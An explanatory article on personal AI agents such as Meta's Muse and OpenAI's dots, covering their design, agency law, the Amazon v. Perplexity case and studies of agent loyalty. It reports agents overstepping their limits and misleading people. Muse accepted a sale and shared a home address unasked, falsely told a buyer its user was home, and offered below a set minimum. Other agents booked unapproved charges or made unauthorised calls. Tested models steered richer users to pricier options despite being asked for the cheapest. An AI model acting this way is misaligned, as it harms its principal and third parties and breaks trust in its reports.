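# Personal AI agents that act on a principal's behalf: delegation, oversight and privacy

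## What a personal AI agent is and whom it involves

A personal AI agent is an AI system that has access to one person's accounts and acts for that person, often without being asked each time. It reads mail and calendars, writes to people, fills in forms, makes bookings and purchases, and sometimes negotiates. The person it acts for is called its principal, a term from the law of agency for anyone who lets someone else act in their name. Setting up an agent is a form of delegation, because the principal gives it both a task and the power to carry it out.

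Until recently, personal AI agents were mostly tools for programmers. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described the September launch of Meta's agent, Muse, as one of the first times a major technology company had released such an agent to the mass market. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed three weeks later with agents it calls dots. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has Grok Bot, and people with some technical skill can run the open-source agent OpenClaw. The four differ a good deal in when they stop to ask the user, but they have much the same parts.

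### The parts of an agent

A personal AI agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model takes in text and images and produces text, but it cannot open a mailbox or press a button by itself. The rest of the agent brings the model things to read and turns what it writes into action. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides an agent into layers: the model, the guardrails and design choices around it, the harness, and the tools.

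The harness is the ordinary software that surrounds the model. It gives the model a list of tools, such as one that searches mail and one that creates a calendar event. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The harness runs the request, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model write again. This repeats until the model writes that the job is done or that it needs an answer from the principal.

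Most tools require an account, so the principal signs in to each service and grants the agent access. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). The level of access probably matters more than the number of apps. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a person can let Muse only read their mail, or both read and send it. An agent that can only read may learn a lot about its principal's life, but it cannot commit the principal to anything.

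Muse and dots each have their own computer in the provider's cloud. Muse's is a virtual machine, a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer and that nobody else's agent can get into. It has a browser, so Muse isn't limited to connected apps. On a website with no special link for software, it can open the page and fill in the form as a person would. Work continues after the principal closes the app. The same machine stores the principal's data and login details. Meta hides passwords and card numbers from Muse but still lets it use them. At checkout, a wallet from the payments company Stripe generates a card number that works once.

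A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent has a memory of stored notes about its principal and other people, which the harness loads when they seem relevant. Muse can act on a detail that its principal mentioned only once. It can also keep facts about the principal's friends, a practice covered in the section on consent.

Another part of an agent is the mechanism that starts it when nobody has typed anything. xAI says that work in Grok Bot can begin from a routine (a task that repeats), a trigger, or a message from another Bot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe plugins that start work when something changes in a connected app, such as new information arriving in a channel. This mechanism distinguishes current agents from earlier assistants more than any other part, because the principal may not learn of a task until it is half done.

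The last part is a checker. In Muse, this is a second agent called the Sentinel. It runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* adds that the Sentinel distinguishes read access from write access. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot's actions, and Grok Bot has a comparable step called Auto Review.

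### One dinner, step by step

A hypothetical example shows how the parts work together. Ana is having dinner with her friend Tom at eight on Thursday. On Tuesday afternoon, her boss adds a client call to her calendar for half past seven on Thursday. Ana is in a meeting and doesn't see it.

The calendar change triggers the agent. It reads the new entry and the old one, then searches Ana's mail for the dinner and finds the thread in which she and Tom settled on a restaurant. It reads the whole thread because the model cannot pick out the relevant lines without reading them. In one line, Tom explains that he can't do Fridays because he drives his mother to dialysis. The harness also loads a stored note that Tom does not eat meat. The agent then opens the restaurant's website in its own browser to see which tables are free.

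The agent also makes more inferences than Ana might expect. Nobody told it that the client call matters more than the dinner, that Tom is busy every Friday, or that Ana would rather move the dinner than cancel it. It guessed these things from the text it had. Each guess is reasonable, but any of them could be wrong. Ana might have known that the call would be short, or that Tom had already moved this dinner twice and would mind a third change.

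The agent then sends Tom a message proposing Saturday and asks the restaurant to change the booking. The message needs a reason, and the true one, a client call, is a fact about Ana's work that she may not want to share. A third flow of information, to the model, is easier to overlook. Each time the loop runs, the harness sends the model the relevant text, which here includes what Tom wrote about his mother. In a hosted product, the model runs on computers that the provider controls or rents.

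Rescheduling the dinner leaves several records. The calendar shows it on Saturday, Ana's sent mail contains the message, and the agent's activity log lists the steps. The agent's memory may also contain a new note that Tom can't do Fridays because his mother has dialysis. That note stays after the dinner is over, so the harness may load it again in March, when Ana asks for help with a birthday present for Tom.

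### The four parties

Ana is the principal, and the company that builds and runs her agent is the provider. Tom is a recipient, meaning a person who receives a message, offer or request from someone else's agent. The person who answers the restaurant's bookings is also a recipient. Tom's mother is a non-user, meaning a person whose information the agent handles although she does not operate it. She sent and received no messages, and has no reason to suspect that information about her kidneys is stored in a data centre.

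One person can have two of these roles. Tom is a recipient when the message arrives, but he was a non-user an hour earlier, when the agent read his old mail. The boss is also a non-user, because of the title of a calendar entry. It is hard to think of a useful errand that involves only the principal, and the companies' own showcase examples involve other people. Meta advertises an agent that suggests a menu for a dinner party and remembers the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that spots a clash in the schedule of a volunteer event and helps to rearrange other people's shifts.

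The provider owns or rents the machine, sets the defaults and decides what happens to the data, even though it sends nothing and asks for nothing during the task. Meta does not share a person's conversations or the contents of the virtual machine with its advertising systems, and people can opt out of having their interactions train its models. The company promised a version for later in 2026 in which only the person holds the encryption key, so Meta cannot access the data. This implies that Meta can access the data in the version it launched.

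Ana has all of these controls. She can disconnect her mail, opt out of training, read the log, or tell Muse to forget something. Tom and his mother have no screen where they can do any of this.

### What a personal agent is not

A chatbot answers when someone writes to it, and its answer stays in the conversation until the person uses it. Ana can delete a poor message to Tom if a chatbot only drafted it, but if an agent sent it, Tom already has it. The distinction is less clear now that ChatGPT can use connected apps. According to OpenAI, from October 27, 2026, people with Apple's iCloud could let it search their mail and update calendar events. A personal agent differs from a chatbot in combining standing access, memory and the ability to start work by itself.

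A company's customer-service bot may have the same parts as a personal agent and also takes actions, but it has a different principal. Presence, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in July, lets businesses deploy agents that answer questions, resolve issues and take approved actions in company systems. When Ana writes to such a bot about her internet bill, it works for the internet company and she is the recipient. Personal agents and company bots will increasingly deal with each other, because lowering a bill is one of the jobs Meta offers to do for people.

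An AI double is a system that somebody has trained or instructed to write, speak or answer as one particular person. Ana's agent, by contrast, writes on her behalf. The distinction is harder to see in practice. If the agent sends a message from Ana's own address, in her usual tone and without saying how it was written, Tom can't tell whether he is dealing with an agent or a double. OpenAI's marketing leans towards the double, with one heading in *Introducing dots* reading "Dots are an extension of you". Some executives already use agents that speak in their place, which are even closer to the boundary between agent and double.

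### The products in late 2026

Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported. It launched first in the United States, on phones and the web. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, much as they would text a friend, and most of what they need is free. Muse can use the apps a person connects and, through its browser, the open web. Without being asked, it makes suggestions, keeps working on goals the person has set, and comes back when something changes. It asks before taking what Meta calls sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A person can also see a full record of what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

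OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026, at its developer conference in San Francisco. Dots are expected to do work ranging from scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements to budgeting and fixing software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. A principal can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it keeps track of the conversation across them. Since October 28, some American subscribers have also been able to text their dot, which texts them unprompted when it has an update. OpenAI lets a dot text only its owner.

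In one launch demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. It places the order only after the user approves. A dot has read-only tools when it does background research that nobody requested. The user can also write Custom Rules that require approval for an action or block it, and can watch and redirect the work in Activity View. The human always does some jobs, such as changing a password.

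ChatGPT's general settings for connected apps show how finely a company can divide consent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes choices that range from refusing an action, to allowing it once, to allowing future low-risk actions on the same account, to "always allow". OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" to people whose employer manages their workspace, or to anyone when an action needs an additional safety review.

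Grok Bot carries out most actions automatically, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*. Auto Review checks each action before the Bot runs a command, uses a connected app or operates its computer. If it flags an action as needing the principal's consent, an approval card appears in the chat with the proposed step and its details. xAI advises people to set explicit limits on actions such as sending messages, publishing, moving money, deleting data and accepting legal terms. It also warns that an approval covers only the proposed action and does not undo work already finished.

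The card waits if the principal started the work in a chat, but if the Bot started by itself, the card expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run. This default is cautious, but xAI explains that the expired card may offer a button to always allow such actions in future, so someone who keeps missing cards can easily stop them. The section on oversight covers how people handle such prompts in practice.

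OpenClaw is harder to describe in these terms because it is software that people install themselves, not a hosted service. Whoever installs it decides which accounts it can reach and which actions need approval, so two copies may behave quite differently. The installer is also responsible for the safeguards. OpenAI has described how it runs persistent agents like OpenClaw inside the company. It confines them to a sandbox (a closed-off environment), reviews their actions automatically, gives each agent its own identity and monitors what it does. A hobbyist is unlikely to build all of these safeguards.

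It is unclear how many people use these agents. Meta designed Muse for "billions of people" but published no user count at launch. OpenAI's release notes from September 29 to October 30 list eligible plans and regions but not the number of dots. Availability is the best available proxy for use, and for dots it has widened quickly. At launch, dots were available to subscribers on the more expensive plans, but individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and made them available in the European countries that had been left out. In large organisations, administrators had to enable dots in September, but they are now on by default. According to Oman Observer, OpenClaw was popular among developers in early September but not yet widespread outside that group.

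Each product would handle Ana's dinner differently. Muse would stop before emailing Tom. A dot could do the reading unprompted, but whether it wrote to him would depend on the permissions and rules Ana had set. Grok Bot might send the message immediately, or it might show Ana a card first. If the card expired while she was still in her meeting, Tom would hear nothing. OpenClaw would do whatever Ana had configured it to do, perhaps months earlier.

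Meta's examples of prompts and xAI's list both concern moments when the agent is about to send or change something, such as a message, a payment or a deletion. Once Ana has connected her mail, reading Tom's thread and keeping a note about his mother are routine. When a prompt does appear, it appears on Ana's phone, not Tom's.

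## Authority: what the agent may do in the principal's name

When Ana's agent asks the restaurant to move her Thursday table to Saturday, the restaurant gives the Thursday table to someone else. If Ana then says she never wanted the change, either she goes without her Thursday dinner or the restaurant has to find her another table. Whoever loses will ask whether the agent had the power to make the change, a question courts have been answering about human agents for centuries.

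### Delegation and tool use

When a person delegates a task to an agent, she hands over some of the choices she would make herself if she were using a tool. Ana decides what to say when she writes an email to Tom, but if she tells her agent to "sort out Thursday", the agent has to pick the new day, the wording and the reason it gives Tom. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls models that produce content on request "copilots" and agents that act towards a goal "autopilots". In its example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, but doesn't say which platform to use, what to trade or how to find customers. The agent has to decide all of that.

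A person can use an agent as a tool and delegate to it within the same hour. What she does with a tool is her own act, so the question of authority doesn't arise. When Grok Bot shows Ana a card with the exact message and she approves it, she has more or less written it herself. When she presses "always allow", she delegates every later message of that kind. The agent may then do something she didn't want, and someone has to bear the consequences.

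### How agency law works between people

Judges made most of the law of agency. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. Canadian and English courts apply broadly similar rules. An agency begins when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another to act for her and under her control, and the other agrees. The principal has the right to control the agent even if she never uses it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that this right lets her assess the agent's work, give new instructions and end the arrangement by revoking the agent's authority.

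Actual authority is the power an agent has because of what the principal said or plainly implied to it. Desai and Riedl illustrate implied authority with a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The boss never mentioned price, so the test is whether the assistant reasonably believed that the boss consented to this way of sending it. Given the urgency, that belief was probably reasonable. In a 1999 case, a federal court in Texas used the same reasoning to find that an agent with authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant also had authority to arrange their housing and transport.

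Implied authority has limits. Kolt (2026), the published version of the same article, notes that an agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes has to go back and ask. It also quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that an agent may use a power for fewer purposes than the agent could. For example, a house-sitter with a key could let anyone in, but the owner gave her the key so she could water the plants.

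Apparent authority, which protects outsiders, is the power an outsider may reasonably believe the agent has because of how the principal presented it. Suppose Ana had a human assistant who had booked tables at the same restaurant for years, and last week Ana privately told him to stop. If he books again, the booking binds Ana, because the restaurant had no way to know and she could have told it. She can then try to recover the cost from the assistant. An agent can't create apparent authority through its own claims, because the outsider's belief has to come from something the principal said or did.

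Whether the agent is bound by a contract also depends on what the outsider knows about the principal. If an agent with authority says whom it represents, the contract is between the outsider and that principal. If it hides the principal's name or existence, the outsider can hold the agent to the contract. Desai and Riedl point out that this gives a human agent a good reason to identify the principal.

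An agent normally may not pass the job to someone else. Kolt gives two exceptions: the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal conveyed, that the principal agrees to a sub-agent, or an emergency arises and the agent can't reach the principal. An agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. These rules already matter for software, since one Grok Bot can set another to work by sending it a message. Existing law only partly answers two questions Kolt raises: whether an AI agent should be able to hire a human sub-agent, and whether a sub-agent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the original human principal.

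Ratification is approval after the fact. If an assistant buys a painting without authority and the principal hangs it on her wall, she has accepted the purchase as fully as if she had ordered it. She must know the material facts when she approves, and she can't accept only the parts of the deal she likes. A principal who reads in the activity log that her agent bought something, says nothing and opens the parcel when it comes has very likely ratified the purchase. If she never looks at the log, she probably hasn't ratified it, because she doesn't know what she would be approving.

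### Where the law fits software and where it breaks

Kolt finds that the problems behind agency law recur with software. Principals can't write complete instructions, and they can't watch every step without losing the benefit of delegating. The legal rule that an agent must interpret instructions sensibly and ask when in doubt is also reasonable for AI agents. Kolt suggests training agents to be uncertain about what their principals want so that they ask more often. The duty of loyalty, which the next section covers, raises harder problems.

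Agency law is hard to apply to software mainly because software is not a legal person and can't consent to a relationship. The Restatement allows only "persons" to be principals or agents, meaning individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe obligations. Without consent, Desai and Riedl conclude, agency law provides no basis for the link between a person and a program. They think the law is useful as a list of harms to avoid, but that applying it directly would be a mistake.

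The test of reasonable belief is another weak point because, as Kolt notes, what an AI agent "knows" remains an open scientific question. A court could get round this by asking what a sensible human assistant would have believed in the agent's place. This is workable, and courts make a similar comparison with an imaginary person when they decide whether a driver was careless.

The most serious gap is financial. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay, owe damages or be personally bound by the contract. Software has no assets to seize, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. The rule for hidden principals, which lets an outsider hold the agent to the contract, fails for the same reason.

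Desai and Riedl think online commerce already fills much of this gap. They imagine a historian, Marla, who asks her agent for any reference to an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent tries to buy a rare book that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, but Marla's card company declines the payment, and the agent reports that it failed. Payment checks like this are a good safeguard against ruinous purchases but do little about ordinary ones. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name* (Vogel, 2026) retells the case of the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee that he had never approved. A credit limit wouldn't block a charge that small. Desai and Riedl also propose that the agent explain what it is about to do, and why, before it takes any step that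 it can't reverse, which fits Yeh's case better.

It isn't clear who the agent's principal is. Agency law presupposes one principal and one agent, but *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. By contrast, Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* contends that nobody can design a legal framework for AI agents from scratch, and that courts should update agency law case by case.

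Both positions can be partly right, because agency law protects outsiders and also disciplines agents. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed, so it works even if the agent is software with no mind or money. The rules that discipline agents do not work on such software. Courts can probably keep the protection for outsiders, but principals will need something to replace the right to sue a bad agent.

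### Contracts and errors by automated systems

Legislatures have already decided that a program can form a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind, which leaves the question of authority open. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 also allows contracts between a person and an electronic agent.

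These statutes also cover some errors. Someone who types 10 instead of 1 while dealing with another party's automated system can sometimes escape the contract if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. The rule doesn't help a principal whose own agent made the mistake.

Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that blame their software. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence in 2024. Desai and Riedl expect more companies to try it. This is one reason they oppose giving software legal personality, which companies could use to avoid liability.

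In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The law of mistake depends on what the parties knew, and programs don't know anything, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known and upheld the trades. That approach suited software that always gave the same output for the same input, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote the rule that produced a particular message.

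Newer law focuses on companies. According to Vogel, California now bars them from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Vogel also mentions a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to make the federal hacking statute cover those who build or run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Neither measure settles how a consumer and the agent's provider should divide a loss.

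### The Toronto keyboard

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported the result for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Within a day Muse had accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and given the buyer Robb's home address. The buyer turned up late at night, and Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of this. He later traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

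No court has ruled on the episode. One way to analyze it is to treat Muse as a human assistant and then consider what changes because Muse is software.

**Accepting the offer.** Robb had put the keyboard up for sale, left the bargaining to Muse and granted a standing permission, so an assistant could reasonably believe that he wanted the keyboard sold. His private expectation that Muse would check with him first counts for little, since actual authority depends on what the principal conveyed. He could reply that access to an account is not an instruction to close a deal, which is Frankel's point about the key. That argument might work against an assistant, but it would not work against the buyer, who saw an acceptance from Robb's own account. The buyer presumably thought he was talking to Robb, so he held no belief about an agent's authority, and a court would probably treat the message as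 Robb's own. The sale likely binds Robb whether or not Muse had actual authority, and he loses whatever extra he could have got by holding out.

**Giving out the address.** Sharing the pickup address looks incidental to the sale, much like the chicken workers' housing, because a buyer can't collect a keyboard without it. A sensible assistant, though, would have agreed a time with Robb first. Muse arguably had authority to give out the address at some point, but its authority to give it to a stranger before Robb knew anyone was coming is much less clear. Whether Muse had authority hardly matters to Robb, because no legal rule can undo the disclosure, even though apparent authority can bind a principal to a promise. Robb could sue a careless human assistant, but with Muse the only possible defendant is Meta, which warns users that the agent can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". Desai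 and Riedl expect providers' terms to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do.

Muse falsely told the buyer that Robb was at home. No assistant could reasonably believe that Robb wanted a stranger misled about this, so Muse had no actual authority to write it. The buyer still had good reason to believe a message from the seller's account, and his loss was a wasted trip and probably an unpleasant few minutes on a doorstep. Under the Restatement, a principal can be liable for a false statement that an agent makes with apparent authority, and the Air Canada decision supports this. But Air Canada is a business that offered its chatbot to the public, and a judge might expect less care from a man trying out a new app. Robb and the buyer made amends, so nobody had to decide whether Robb was liable.

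With another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Muse had no actual authority to do this, because it went against an express instruction. But the limit doesn't bind a buyer who can't see it, so Robb would probably have had to honour a sale at that price. He could have claimed the $100 from a human assistant, but Muse has no money to recover. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press and said nothing more.

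If Robb had handed over the keyboard knowing everything Muse had done, he would have ratified the sale, but he would still have had no remedy for the night-time visit. For all four acts, Robb or the buyer bears the loss first, and Meta is liable only if one of them can show that it did something wrong. Vogel wants companies to decide before release who investigates an assistant's unauthorised acts, who can stop them and how to compensate the user. For Robb's $100, a published refund rule would have been more useful than agency law.

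### May a user send an agent to someone else's website?

Muse did its selling on Facebook, which belongs to Meta. Many errands take an agent to a site whose owner has no connection with the provider and may not want the agent there. The case for letting it in runs as follows:

1. The user may do the task on the site herself. Amazon lets a customer log in, compare products and buy them.
2. What a person may do herself, she may generally do through someone else, apart from personal acts such as voting or sitting an exam.
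3. Her agent does nothing on the site that she could not do, since it uses her account and sees her pages.
4. The site has no good reason to treat her agent differently from her own hand, just as it has no good reason to care which browser she uses.
5. She may therefore send the agent, and the site should not stop it.

A site owner can object that the customer's permission to shop comes from the site's terms, which could require her to shop in person. The old principle that people may act through others governs what happens when an outsider deals with an agent, but it doesn't oblige the outsider to do so. Desai and Riedl compare businesses that refuse agents to restaurants that take no online reservations, or no reservations at all. They think businesses should know when an AI agent is acting so that they can turn it away if it performs badly.

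The agent also goes somewhat beyond what the user could do, because it may work much faster and usually sends what it sees to its provider. Most of the platforms' objections come from these differences.

Security is the objection they raise most forcefully. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called one such shopping tool "uniquely reckless". According to Vogel, large financial institutions reported in October 2026 that personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts, and one agent had called a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were not cyberattacks. Both statements can be true, because a customer can consent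 to a risk to her own account but not to a risk to the bank's other customers. Banks could compromise by admitting only agents that have passed a check.

Congestion is an easier problem to address, and it justifies slowing agents down but not banning them. Desai and Riedl imagine a natural disaster after which many agents try to buy hand sanitiser at once and crash a shop's website. Sites already limit how many requests one visitor can make in a given time, and they can apply the same limits to agents.

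Fraud is harder to detect because a customer's agent and a thief with the customer's password can look alike to the site. Desai and Riedl rely on the checks that card companies and shops already run, including alerts and chargebacks (reversed payments). These protect the buyer better than the seller, who may have shipped the goods before the payment is reversed. The case for allowing agents is much stronger if they identify themselves, but Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its agent's activity as human browsing.

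The last objection is that agents bypass the way a shop designs its pages to sell things. A shop places advertisements and suggestions along the way to a purchase, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable item skips them. But customers never had a duty to look at advertisements. Amazon also has a stake in the matter, since it has its own shopping agent, Rufus, which it said was on course to bring in an extra $10 billion in sales in a year. A shop can still have a legitimate interest in how it presents its goods, but whether that interest should outweigh the customer's convenience is a question more for competition policy than for hacking law.

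### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute over AI shopping agents first reached court under anti-hacking law. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. As The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* recounts, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A district court in California found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. In March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of those accounts while the case went on.

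The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order on August 4, 2026. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) gives the reasoning. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The three judges held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which they read to mean a person. They considered the Assistant a tool, so the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user.

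Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined in support of Perplexity, stated that Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. The judges found this consistent with both sides' descriptions and decided that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not, by itself, entry.

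The result might have been different if the court had adopted a comparison that Judge Eric Tung raised at the hearing in June. According to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, he suggested that the user could be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. That comparison would have brought the case closer to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. The judges in the Amazon case thought the earlier decisions were a poor fit and chose the comparison to a tool.

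The ruling helps people who want to send agents to websites, but the court did not adopt the argument for a right to delegate. If the Assistant is a tool, the user has not delegated access to anyone, so the court did not have to decide whether she could. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges addressed who accesses Amazon's computers rather than whether Perplexity had authorisation. The judges did have some sympathy for the wider argument. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

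The decision may not apply to the agents in the previous section. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court ruled on the specific facts of the case, which included a browser on the user's machine. Muse and dots run in the provider's cloud. When Muse opens a shop's website, a machine under Meta's control requests the page, so the shop would have a stronger argument that Meta is the one accessing the site. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

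Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, according to Rijo. Those terms bind the customer, and if she is the one who accesses the site, she also breaks them when her agent goes where they forbid.

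## Loyalty: whose interests the agent serves

An agent can stay within its authority and still put someone else's interests ahead of its principal's. If Ana asks her agent for a Chicago hotel under $200 a night, she has authorised any room below that price, including one at a hotel that pays the agent's provider a commission. The law of agency covers this with a separate duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to serve the principal's interests before its provider's or anyone else's.

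### Loyalty, obedience and competence

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines loyalty as putting the other party's interests ahead of one's own. Loyalty is easy to confuse with obedience, which is doing what the principal said, and with competence, which is doing it well. An agent can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Lawyers deal with competence under the duty of care, which the Lab defines as taking reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm.

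Suppose Ana tells her agent to accept her internet company's renewal offer. Her mail suggests that she finds the bill too high, so the agent, which earns nothing from anyone, haggles instead. It haggles badly, and the offer expires. The agent was loyal to Ana, but it was neither obedient nor competent.

If Ana asks for a Chicago hotel under $200, the agent might book a $199 room because the hotel pays a commission, and overlook that it is an hour from her meeting. The agent would have followed her instruction but otherwise failed to serve her interests.

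Or Ana might tell the agent to cancel a film subscription that the agent's provider sells. The agent finds the cancellation page, discovers a discount for departing customers, and negotiates another year at half price. It negotiates very competently, but Ana asked it to cancel, and the provider benefits by keeping her as a customer.

Human agents are usually disloyal for a reason, such as a kickback. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that duties like loyalty and care depend on judgment and self-protective motives that software lacks. But an agent can cost its principal money even without a motive, because its provider can build in a preference for sellers that pay the provider, or training can unintentionally give the model a habit that helps sellers. The experiments below all examine how models behave when nobody has told them to favour a seller.

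### Shopping for rich and poor users

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested whether an agent that can read its user's mail shops differently for rich and poor people. They invented 32 users, all named Alex, one for each combination of two levels of finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every rich Alex therefore had a poor counterpart who was otherwise the same. Each had a profile and an inbox of ten emails, with the same subject lines for rich and poor but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, one Alex had capital gains of $847,000 and another had wages of $31,400.

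The agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 options and returned five recommendations. The catalogue held flights from Denver to Chicago at $91 to $883, health insurance plans in one Colorado postal area, or doctoral programmes in computer science. Prices never changed, so the agent could affect the outcome only through its picks. The gap was the average price of the five picks for the rich users minus the average for the poor ones, so a gap of zero means that wealth made no difference to the average price.

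They varied the request and the agent's access to personal information. Alex asked for a flight without stating a preference, or for the cheapest flight, the most comfortable, or one under $200. Across 14 access conditions, the agent saw nothing about Alex, the whole profile, the profile with one attribute blocked, or an inbox where it could open only a limited number of emails. The team ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the Qwen family.

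Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every type of purchase for which they gave enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall, with gaps between rich and poor users of $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance. Personal information raised prices for rich users more than it lowered them for poor users. Compared with the recommendations of an agent that knew nothing about Alex, the average flight cost $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor users. Insurance cost $172 more for rich users and $14 less for poor users.

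When Alex asked only for "a flight", the agent did not clearly do anything wrong. A rich traveller may well want more legroom, and a human travel agent would make the same guess. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether these users were worse off. The request for the cheapest flight is a much better test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest Google model in the study, recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The agent had to list five flights, so an average above $91 is not a failure in itself, but both users should have got the same five. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the model with the largest effect overall mostly followed a plain instruction. The models' output rarely included any mention that they had weighed price against anything else.

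These average prices don't show how many answers were disobedient. The $208 could come from a moderate upsell every time or from an occasional business-class seat.

The following flight gaps, in dollars, show how much the agent's access mattered. They average over all four kinds of request.

| Model | Full profile | Finances blocked | Employment blocked | Two emails | Whole inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
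| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 4 | 224 | 248 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 17 | 197 | 175 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | −11 | 117 | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | −1 | 123 | 149 | 41 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | −2 | 25 | 13 | 5 |

Blocking the financial part of the profile almost eliminated the gap. Blocking employment usually widened it, probably because the agent then relied more on the financial details it could still see. For GPT-5.5, the insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month. An agent with two emails often steered more than one with the whole inbox because of which emails it opened. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the two financial ones in 97% of trials. With subject lines alone, no model showed a reliable gap.

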